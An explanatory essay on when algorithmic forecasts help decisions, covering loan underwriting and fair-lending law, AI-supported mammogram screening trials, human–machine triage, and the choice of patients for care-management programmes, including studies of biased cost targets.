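*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examines when loan officers should overrule an algorithm. The experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Lu described the results in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Officers who saw the factors did not disagree much more often, but they did so at better moments, typically when the factors seemed to contradict one another. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Most of the benefit came from approving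 good applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without a significant rise in bad loans. Much as in Meehl's broken-leg case, an officer with a specific reason to doubt a forecast does better than one who simply trusts their own experience, though here the reason could come from the algorithm's explanation as well as from a fact missing from the file.

Pay matters in small-business lending too. In July 2024 the Chinese company began judging officers on their default rates as well as on how many loans they approved. Soft information then contributed more to profit, and home-town ties did less damage. However, departing from the software's advice on borrowers with other debts became more costly, as did deciding at busy times of day and feeling pressure to keep up with colleagues.

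### Default, profit and the borrower

A lender's profit depends on more than whether borrowers default. About 23.5% of the human-underwritten car loans ended in default, a rate that would ruin the lender in the example above. The car lender still made money because it charged 19.3% interest on average, collected payments until borrowers defaulted, and could then sell their cars.

Most lenders also choose the interest rate, and then a forecast is no longer enough. Let $r$ be the rate, $w(r)$ the chance that the customer or dealer accepts the offer, $p(r)$ the chance of default at that rate, $G(r)$ the gain from a loan that is repaid and $L$ the loss from one that is not. The expected profit is

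$$w(r)\,\big[(1-p(r))\,G(r)-p(r)\,L\big]$$

A higher rate increases $G$, but it may drive customers away and make it harder for those who stay to repay. The lender's own action causes both effects, so estimating them requires causal evidence. Approving or refusing a loan on fixed terms is therefore close to an umbrella problem, but setting the rate is not. The car-loan experiment avoids having to estimate $w$ or $p$ at every rate by comparing two complete ways of bidding. The software's bids did better overall, though the experiment can't establish whether they were the best available.

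Profit is also a poor measure of whether the borrower is better off. On a five-year car loan repaid in full, an extra 0.44 percentage points of interest a year adds up to about 1.5% of the amount borrowed. Higher interest rates could therefore account for perhaps as much as half of the software's 2.7-point lead in profit, and borrowers pay that part. Borrowers who default can lose the car and, if the lender sues, part of their wages.

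The problem is clearer at the Chinese company. When borrowers don't pay, its collectors may contact their relatives, acquaintances and business partners to shame them into paying. Partly for this reason, the company nearly always recovers at least the principal, and a loan it collects this way can still look like a success in the profit figures. Conversely, some decisions that reduced profit may have been good for borrowers, since officers on average charged less interest and gave people longer to repay. Lending therefore does well on the objective test as a private company's decision about its own money, but much worse if the aim includes the borrower's welfare, which is an omitted payoff.

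### The applicants nobody lent to

Repayment records have selective labels: they cover only applicants who received loans, just as records of missed court dates cover only defendants whom a judge released. A model trained on past borrowers may be too pessimistic about the people the lender refused, or too optimistic if the lender had good reasons that the file doesn't show.

Retraining the model on new loans doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender starts by accepting only a group that makes up a tenth of them. These borrowers all repay, so retraining makes the model as confident as it can be that belonging to this group is a good sign. The model is so simple that it can raise one group's rating only by lowering the other's, so the lender keeps refusing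 the other nine-tenths of applicants, who would also have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming a range for how likely the refused applicants were to repay, and training the model against the worst case in that range. This limits how far the model can go wrong, but how tight the limit is depends on how much the lender already knows about the people it refused.

Reject inference uses statistics to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. One approach needs a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but played no part in the decision to lend. Suppose that, among borrowers with otherwise identical files, 30% of those who repaid and 60% of those who defaulted had recently moved house, and that the lender ignored moves. If 45% of the refused applicants had recently moved, half of them would have defaulted, because 45% is halfway between 30% and 60%. If the two figures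 were instead 30% and 31%, an error of half a percentage point in the share of refused applicants who had moved would change the estimated default rate by 50 percentage points.

Real lenders seem to be in the second situation. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed data from a German bank that he and colleagues had first studied in 2013. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. In 2013 they used the time people had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, because it had almost no bearing on who was accepted. Bücker now finds that it had almost no bearing on who defaulted either, with a test statistic of 0.33 when he looks for at least 10. He and his colleagues had estimated that, among people with similar files, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for those who would repay. By his new, admittedly rough calculation,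 the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 630,000 times.

None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics would have worked better. Only the credit bureau score predicted default well enough, but the bank had relied on it heavily in deciding whom to accept. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million applications to the US company Lending Club, where the credit score influenced the decision about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

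He also proves that this was to be expected. Suppose a scorecard predicts default as well as it can from the file, and the lender's decisions depend on the file only through the score. Any characteristic that improves the forecast changes the score, and so changes who gets a loan. A characteristic that the lender ignored therefore would not have improved the scorecard's forecast. There are exceptions. For example, if very short and very long employment both signal risk, a scorecard that can only fit straight lines will miss the pattern, and an analyst could use it. But a lender with a good scorecard can't count on finding such a gap, so it may never learn from its own records how the people it refused would have repaid.

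A more direct solution is to lend to a random sample of people whom the lender would normally refuse. With the payoffs from the start of this section, a loan to someone with a 30% chance of default loses $660 on average, so a thousand of them would cost $660,000. A large bank could afford that, though the test would put some borrowers in default. The money would be best spent on applicants the lender knows least about. The German bank accepted 63.4% of its existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones, so it had very little evidence about whether new customers repay.

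### Measuring discrimination by profit

The usual way to check a lender for discrimination is to compare approval rates or interest rates between groups. But if one group really is more likely to default, a difference in these rates doesn't show that the lender treated its members unfairly. Comparing default rates among borrowers can also mislead. If a lender forecasts perfectly and accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, most accepted borrowers in one group may have a risk of 2% and most in another a risk of 8%. The second group will then default more often even though the lender applied the same rule to both.

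*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) compares the profits on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, the higher interest paid by riskier borrowers should make up for their extra defaults, and every group's loans should earn about the same return. A group whose loans earn more has probably paid too much for its level of risk.

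They applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019, with no human involvement in approval or pricing. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this measure, the platform had favoured Black borrowers and men. A simple comparison of prices would probably have suggested the opposite, since the platform aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers than from White borrowers, and from men than from women. Those higher targets also rule out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the platform had deliberately accepted lower returns on safer loans.

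The cause seems to be poor calibration. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same data, leaving out race and gender. The model underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and overestimated them for women. Adding race and gender corrected the errors.

The profit test depends on some strong assumptions. Coots and colleagues had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. More importantly, the test covers only people who received loans. A lender could earn equal returns from every group of borrowers while turning away many people in one group who would have repaid, and the test would not detect it. The test also treats the risk of default as a fair basis for charging more, whatever caused that risk. Someone who thinks that past discrimination made some people poorer, and that lenders should not charge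 them for it, will disagree with this definition of fairness even if the calculations are correct.

### Fair-lending law in 2026

US law restricts how lenders may use forecasts, but the restrictions weakened in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans disparate treatment, meaning decisions based on characteristics such as race or sex. Courts had also applied it to disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group and the lender can't justify the practice by creditworthiness.

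On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, removed the test for discriminatory effects from its rules and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The law firm Husch Blackwell notes in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* that the agency had never taken this view in nearly 50 years. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

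The new rule took effect on 21 July, but another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warned in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the agency's reading. Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community development organisations filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Rouzer's organisation, which represents the plaintiffs, points out that mortgage lenders still refuse applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. Coots and colleagues would object that such comparisons can miss other things a lender knows about risk. But their findings come from personal loans on one online platform and don't show that mortgage lenders are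 fair.

The platform's model appears to overcharge women, but under the new rule such an unintended error no longer breaches the Act. The correction that Coots and colleagues tested would still be illegal, because it uses race and gender to set prices. The rule also bars lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which some had set up to help groups that had faced discrimination.

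Lenders must notify applicants they turn down, and those applicants are entitled to the main reasons. A lender can decide by score, but it must still be able to say what in the applicant's file led to the refusal.

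## Reading mammograms

Reading a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is unusually easy to score because a screening programme learns whether it was right about most of the women it sends home. A cancer that a reader missed will usually show up later, through symptoms or at the next screening. A lender, by contrast, rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If a woman is recalled and has a biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue and establishes whether it is cancer. The reader also has a narrow question to answer, which is whether the image looks suspicious enough to recall the woman for more tests. As with any diagnosis, the reader's answer doesn't change whether the disease is there.

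The system's score depends heavily on how long the women are followed up. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammogram-reading system on old images from 115,973 women screened by the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The system caught 91% of the cancers that the original screening found. But 39 months of records showed that even more cancers came to light afterwards. When these were included, the system caught 54% of all the cancers and the first human reader caught 44%. Some of the later cancers were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening, so no reader could have caught them all. Still, the 91% results from selective labels, since it leaves out the cancers that the human readers missed.

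### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

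Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on the first 80,000 women. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, roughly nine-tenths of the total, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or higher, but radiologists saw the marks only after reading the image without them. They were instructed to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The score therefore determined how much attention each mammogram got, but a radiologist still read all of them.

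| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer that it correctly cleared. Radiologists also made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (46,345 compared with 83,231) for the first 80,000 women.

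### Why interval cancers are the better target

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Better reading could have caught those, but it can't catch a tumour that starts growing after the screening.

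Finding harmless cancers raises a programme's detection count but doesn't reduce the number of interval cancers. In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, which leaves a difference of 65 to explain. Many of these would probably have been found at the next screening, so the AI only brought their diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may account for some. Sensitivity can't separate these possibilities because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 77%, and shrink its lead from about 7 percentage points to 3.

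Interval cancers are an inconvenient target because they are rare and take two years to count. The whole trial had only 175. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the trial did not establish that. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but the comparisons were descriptive and the numbers were small.

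### Overdiagnosis, deaths and treatment

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the woman's life. A biopsy can't reveal it, because the pathologist can't tell from the cells what they would have done. Once doctors have treated the cancer, nobody can find out whether it would have harmed her. A positive biopsy is therefore an excellent measure of whether a woman has cancer, but only a proxy for whether finding it helps her.

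In MASAI's interim report, 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group were in situ, meaning that they had not grown into the surrounding tissue. Some cancers of this kind never do. The final tally looked better, and an expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is reasonable, since screening is supposed to catch such cancers early, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a harmless invasive cancer would look the same.

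Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect of AI on either is unknown. Longer follow-up could help measure overdiagnosis. If the control group catches up on the 65 cancers over the next few screening rounds, the AI was finding them earlier. If it never catches up, some of the women with those cancers probably had treatment they didn't need.

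Even when a cancer does need treatment, the doctor and patient still have to choose a treatment, considering how surgery or drugs would affect this particular tumour and which side effects the patient would accept. The risk score contains neither piece of information, and a more accurate forecast would not add it. The same is true of treatment decisions based on predicted survival.

### Setting the recall threshold

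A risk score also needs a threshold for recalling women. As with surgery and loans, the right threshold depends on the payoffs, here the benefit of finding a cancer now and the harm of recalling a healthy woman. Biopsies and follow-up can show whether the forecasts are accurate, but not how that benefit compares with that harm.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) illustrates the trade-off between finding more cancers and adding checks and recalls. At one screening centre, AI selected 1,345 mammograms for an additional human check. The readers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. In a simulation with a stricter threshold, there were 896 extra checks, 45 recalls and 10 cancers. The looser threshold found an average of one cancer for every five recalls, but compared with the stricter one, it took 449 more checks and 10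 more recalls to find one more cancer. A programme choosing between the two needs to weigh that additional cancer against the additional checks and recalls, and reasonable people could disagree about which threshold is better.

A threshold can also stop working when circumstances change. In the second part of the NHS study, Google's system read 9,266 new mammograms from 12 London sites, without affecting anyone's care. Kelly and colleagues had set the thresholds using older mammograms, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reset the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the readers in both services. The team wanted the system to stay within two percentage points of the readers, but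 in the second service it was still well outside that range.

The system ranked the new mammograms as well as the old ones, scoring 0.98 on both when the researchers counted only cancers found at screening. As in the radiotherapy example, the ranking score did not reveal the problem. New X-ray machines were probably part of the cause, because in the older data the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients had changed.

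When the team reset the thresholds, nobody yet knew which women had cancer, so the team had to use the recall rate as a rough proxy for accuracy. Recalls can rise because of false alarms or because more women have cancer. Tying the system to the readers' recall rate also assumes that the readers were balancing missed cancers against needless recalls about right. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether it would be better to accept more false alarms and find more cancers.

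Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) found similar variation between programmes in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Across 14 studies of AI reading alone, the average ranking score was 0.89, but the range they estimated for a new programme was 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that each programme has to test a system on its own patients before using it.

### Which cases to leave to the machine

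MASAI gave more human attention to the images with the highest risk of cancer. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, propose dividing cases by who is likely to make fewer mistakes. Let $g(x)$ be the machine's expected error on case $x$, and $f(x,k)$ the doctors' expected error if $k$ of them look at it. The machine alone handles a set of cases $S$, doctors handle the remaining set $T$, and there are $B$ human readings to go round. The best division solves

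$$\min\; \sum_{x\in S} g(x)+\sum_{x\in T} f(x,k_x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x\in T}k_x\le B$$

Their practical version gives every case in $T$ the same number of readings. If a clinic can afford $c$ readings per case and the machine takes a share $\alpha$ of the cases, each remaining case gets $c/(1-\alpha)$ readings. Every case then has a triage score,

$$\tau(x)=f\!\left(x,\tfrac{c}{1-\alpha}\right)-g(x)$$

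and the machine takes the cases where this is highest, because that is where doctors would do worst by comparison. For example, a clinic that can afford one reading per image could leave half the images to the machine and have two doctors look at each of the others.

Raghu and colleagues tried dividing images between doctors and a machine, using photographs of the retina that doctors check for eye damage from diabetes. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of images and the machine alone on about 4%. Dividing the images reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors were less likely than the machine to err on about 5% of the images, and they could also spend more time on the images they kept.

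The researchers also identified a group of images, 44% of the total, on which the machine made no errors. They set the cutoff for this group at the point where errors began in the same test images, so a group selected the same way from new images would probably contain a few errors. Their error rate also counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which few patients would accept.

Leaving the low-scoring mammograms to AI alone would put some women at risk. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a Transpara score of 10. The other 10–13% had lower scores, in the range that only one radiologist read in MASAI. AI might be able to read the very lowest-scoring mammograms safely without a radiologist, but MASAI did not test this.

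*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes an NHS study of a different division of work, in which Google's system replaced the second of two readers. The researchers used old mammograms from about 45,600 women at two centres. When the first reader and the system disagreed, a pair of human readers made the final decision. One centre also sent this pair the cases where the first reader and the system had both recommended recall.

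Before the final readers reviewed the cases, either the first reader or the system had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later became interval cancers, about twice as many as two human readers had. After the final review, the figure was only 8.8%, compared with 5.9% when humans did all the reading. The arrangement saved an estimated 40% of reading time but did not find cancers noticeably earlier, because the final readers dismissed most of the system's early warnings.

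The readers overruled the system on 93 women who had cancer, but also on 2,307 who did not. Of the 84 women whose missed cancer the researchers could locate, 36 had a mark from the system only in the wrong place. These count as correct recalls in the score, but a reader who looked at the marked spot would have had good reason to dismiss it. The readers could also compare each image with the woman's earlier mammograms, which the system did not use.

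### Testing whether experts add anything

The earlier mammograms are like Meehl's broken leg, a relevant fact that the formula never receives. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to test whether experts make use of such facts. Suppose $Y$ is 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and $X$ is the data available to the algorithms. A group of patients $S$ is indistinguishable to a set of algorithms if, for every algorithm $f$ in the set,

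$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)\big|\le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. In other words, within the group, no algorithm's forecast has much to do with who is ill. If experts' judgments $\hat Y$ still track the disease there, the experts are contributing something that those algorithms lack. Using their judgments then reduces the squared error by at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2$, less a margin of $2\varepsilon$.

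This test differs from the triage score because an expert may make more errors than the algorithm on a group of patients and still know something useful about those patients.

The three researchers applied the test to eight algorithms and three radiologists checking 500 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The radiologists did about as well as the algorithms overall, but all eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients, or 29.6%. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those without a collapsed lung and missed 16% of those who had one. The radiologist could therefore tell some of these patients apart, though whether using that judgment would be an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is. The correct answers were set by a majority vote of five other radiologists, which may overstate the radiologists' accuracy, since people with the same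 training tend to make the same mistakes.

Alur and colleagues used the same idea to divide up decisions in the study of emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. They sorted patients into seven groups within which simple algorithms could not predict who would come to harm. Adding the doctors' judgment did not significantly reduce the average squared error. But for each group a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide, which gives $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible policies.

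One of these policies leaves a single group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of patients who would not come to harm, compared with 77.0% when doctors decide every case. It also admits slightly fewer of the patients who would come to harm, 97.4% compared with 99.7%. US and international guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of these patients, so a hospital that followed them would have to reject this policy even though it avoids needless admissions.

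## Choosing patients for extra care

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, in which nurses and other staff give additional help to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to choose patients. Nobody records directly how much a patient needs extra care, so the software often predicts the patient's future costs instead, because insurers record costs.

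*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, examined one widely used algorithm of this kind, using scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large health system. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the programme automatically picked out patients for enrolment if they were at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost. For those between the 55th and 96th percentiles, it consulted the patient's doctor.

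Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the US health foundation NIHCM. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

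Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy, which raised the Black share to 46.5%. Anyone who had only compared the original 17.7% with the Black share of the whole sample, 12%, would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

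### Right about cost, wrong about need

The algorithm's cost forecasts were about equally good for both groups. Let $s$ be the score, $C$ the patient's later cost and $H$ the number of chronic illnesses. Then roughly

$$E[C\mid s,\text{Black}] = E[C\mid s,\text{White}]\quad\text{but}\quad E[H\mid s,\text{Black}] > E[H\mid s,\text{White}]$$

Both can be true because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A correct forecast of $8,000 could then be for a White patient with four illnesses or a Black patient with five. More data or a better model would make the cost forecast more accurate, but a Black patient would still need one more illness to get the same forecast.

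Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The obvious check, comparing forecasts with recorded outcomes for each group, can miss it because the recorded outcome is itself the source of the bias.

Cost was a defensible choice because sicker people tend to cost more and health systems want to limit spending. If the aim were only to find expensive patients, the algorithm would pass the measure test. It fails because the programme was supposed to find people with complex health needs, and cost is a worse proxy for need in one group than in the other.

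Obermeyer and colleagues took the finding to the algorithm's maker, which confirmed it in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 84% according to NIHCM and 86% according to Chicago Booth. They measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than White patients with the same score. A model partly trained to predict chronic conditions was likely to do well on that measure, so the figure may somewhat overstate the improvement. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

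A re-analysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), compared two simple models built from the original study's variables. Training on the number of conditions instead of cost narrowed the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, about a third of the average patient's 1.35. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check for racial bias alone would not have shown. The model trained on conditions had no such gap.

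### What the Camden trial found

Even a perfect measure of need would not show whether the programme helps the patient. The best-known test of this was in Camden, New Jersey, where the Camden Coalition sends nurses, social workers and community health workers to visit patients who have just left hospital. They arrange appointments and accompany patients to them, help with medicines, and connect patients with social services. Eligible patients were about 0.5% of the city's population and accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

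A trial that began in 2014 randomly assigned 800 of these patients to the programme or to usual care. Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues (2024) report the main result alongside new data in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination*. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme were back in hospital, compared with 61.7% of those receiving usual care. After adjustment, the rate was 0.8 percentage points higher in the programme group, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 6 points to a rise of nearly 8.

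The programme's patients were 38 percentage points less likely to be admitted to hospital in the six months after they joined than in the six months before. Admissions fell by a similar amount among patients who got usual care, so without a control group the programme would have looked much more effective than it was. This is regression to the mean, in which people chosen because they are at an unusually bad point tend to move back towards their own average, whatever anyone does for them. Patients had to be in hospital to join, and to have had another admission in the previous six months, so many joined when they were at their worst. Compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before they joined, the programme's patients' chance of admission had risen by 29 points.

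The same thing happens to spending. *Preventing Tomorrow's High-Cost Claims* (2025), a commentary based on 13.1 million people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, found that spending on the costliest 0.64% fell by 41.6% in 2019. It recommends concentrating on people whose risk is rising, a group whose spending nearly doubled. That would avoid some wasted effort, but a forecast that someone's costs will rise doesn't show that a nurse's visits would prevent the increase.

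Poor delivery might explain the Camden result, since the staff often missed their own deadlines for visits. Finkelstein and colleagues checked this with Medicaid records for 561 of the patients. The programme did change the care people received, raising the share who saw a clinician at an office within 14 days from about 27% to 42%, but readmissions still did not fall significantly. Its founder, Jeffrey Brenner, said, "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially." He thought that patients who lacked housing and other support needed more than coordination.

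The average may also hide patients who did benefit. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) used pre-trial information to estimate who would take an active part. Among the 20% most likely to do so, 19.0% of the programme's patients returned to hospital within 30 days, against 31.2% of the control group. At 180 days the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, but that difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because the group had only 156 people, the researchers compared many outcomes and subgroups, and several of them worked for the Coalition. However, these patients had had fewer recent admissions than the rest, so the heaviest users of hospitals may not be the patients such a programme helps most.

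Other programmes have done better. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022) reports a randomised evaluation in which care management was associated with lower medical spending. The Camden result therefore shows only that very ill and very expensive patients don't necessarily benefit from care management, not that it never works.

### Ranking patients by expected benefit

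Liu, Raji and colleagues contrast choosing patients by risk with choosing those whom the programme would help most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much benefit can differ from need. A comatose patient on a ventilator will cost a great deal but can hardly use help with appointments. Someone who has just started insulin, or whose insurer has refused to pay for a medicine, may cost much less and gain much more from the programme.

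One study compared ranking patients by risk with ranking them by predicted benefit. It covered 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all from the 30% with the highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of risk. The other switched to ranking them by the predicted reduction in visits, which a model estimated by comparing past patients who had received extra care with similar ones who had not. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking favoured people with newer illnesses, missed medication and insurance problems, while the risk ranking favoured those with many long-standing conditions.

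Clinics that ranked by benefit had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, about half the number expected. This seems too large a drop, because fewer than a third of the patients ever engaged with the programme. Sheth and colleagues estimate that those patients had 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months, which would lower the average for everyone by only about 64. The margins of error are wide enough to cover the discrepancy, but the two groups of clinics may also have differed in some other way, since nobody assigned them at random. Four of the five researchers work for the company that runs the programme and could profit from the algorithm.

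The small overlap between the rankings is more convincing than the size of the effect, and it shows that the choice between need and benefit matters in practice. The choice also involves values, because ranking by benefit may pass over the sickest people if they are hard to help. "Benefit" here means fewer hospital visits, which leaves out whether patients feel better or can cope at home.

### A better forecast, more places or a better programme

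A health system with some money to spend could improve its forecast, but it could also pay for more places or make the programme itself more effective. Juan Carlos Perdomo compares the first two options in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Let $\alpha$ be the share of patients for whom the programme has room, and let $\gamma_s^2$ be the share of the variation in benefit that the forecast explains. If benefits follow a normal distribution, the value of slightly more places, relative to the value of an equally small increase in $\gamma_s$, is about

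$$\frac{\gamma_s}{\alpha}$$

Suppose the forecast explains 4% of the variation, so that $\gamma_s$ is 0.2, and the programme has room for 2% of patients. The ratio is then 10, so making room for one more patient in every hundred does about ten times as much good as raising $\gamma_s$ from 0.20 to 0.21. Adding the places is better value unless it costs more than ten times as much as improving the forecast.

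An invented programme with 200 places for 10,000 patients makes larger changes easier to follow. The number of hospital days it would save varies between patients, with a standard deviation of one day. The table gives the total days saved, first if the programme would save the average patient one day, and then if it would save them none.

| | Average effect: one day | Average effect: none |
|---|---|---|
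| 200 places, $\gamma_s=0.2$ | 297 | 97 |
| Better forecast, $\gamma_s=0.4$ | 394 | 194 |
| 400 places | 572 | 172 |
| One more day avoided per patient | 497 | 297 |

If the programme helps most people, doubling the number of places achieves the most, even though the better forecast explains four times as much of the variation. If the average effect is zero, as it may have been in Camden, adding places achieves the least and improving the programme achieves the most. The best choice also depends on what each improvement costs.

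Perdomo limits the result to cases where the help benefits most people, its costs are known, and the forecast predicts the benefit itself. The last condition is demanding because even an accurate forecast of spending might explain none of the variation in benefit, in which case the programme would do as well by choosing patients at random.

A health system may not need to score individuals. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) compared individual forecasts with statistics about whole hospitals or neighbourhoods. In their model, individual forecasts did better only when the hospitals or neighbourhoods were fairly equal and the budget was large. Where a few neighbourhoods are much worse off than the rest, sending the nurses there may work as well as using individual forecasts, or better.

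### Targets since 2019

Cost is still a common target. Sheth and colleagues write that Medicaid programmes typically choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. A trade report on AI models for care management (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025) describes a study that judged a model by the share of the top 5% of future spenders it found. The model found 41% of them, compared with 29% for an older method. An article from HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, defends projected cost as one of the most practical indicators of how complex a patient's care will be.

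Some developers add other information to cost forecasts. *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management* still predicts cost but cites advice to combine such forecasts with a clinical assessment of need. The *RSST Transparency Document* (2025) from DHCS, California's Medicaid agency, describes an algorithm that also looks for people who use too little essential care, the people a cost forecast is most likely to miss. These examples aren't a survey, but they show that some developers kept predicting cost after the 2019 study.

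Analysts now also ask language models to build such predictors. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a synthetic dataset from the 2019 study and asked for code to predict patients' costs. Some patients in the data had already been in the care programme, which may have lowered their later costs and made them seem to need less help. One remedy is to train only on patients outside the programme. Without guidance, none of the 180 usable answers from the older models dealt with the problem, and only 3 of 150 from the newest did. Another 60 of those 150 mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the request explained how the programme affects costs and how the health system would use the predictions, nearly all of the newest models' answers handled the problem correctly.

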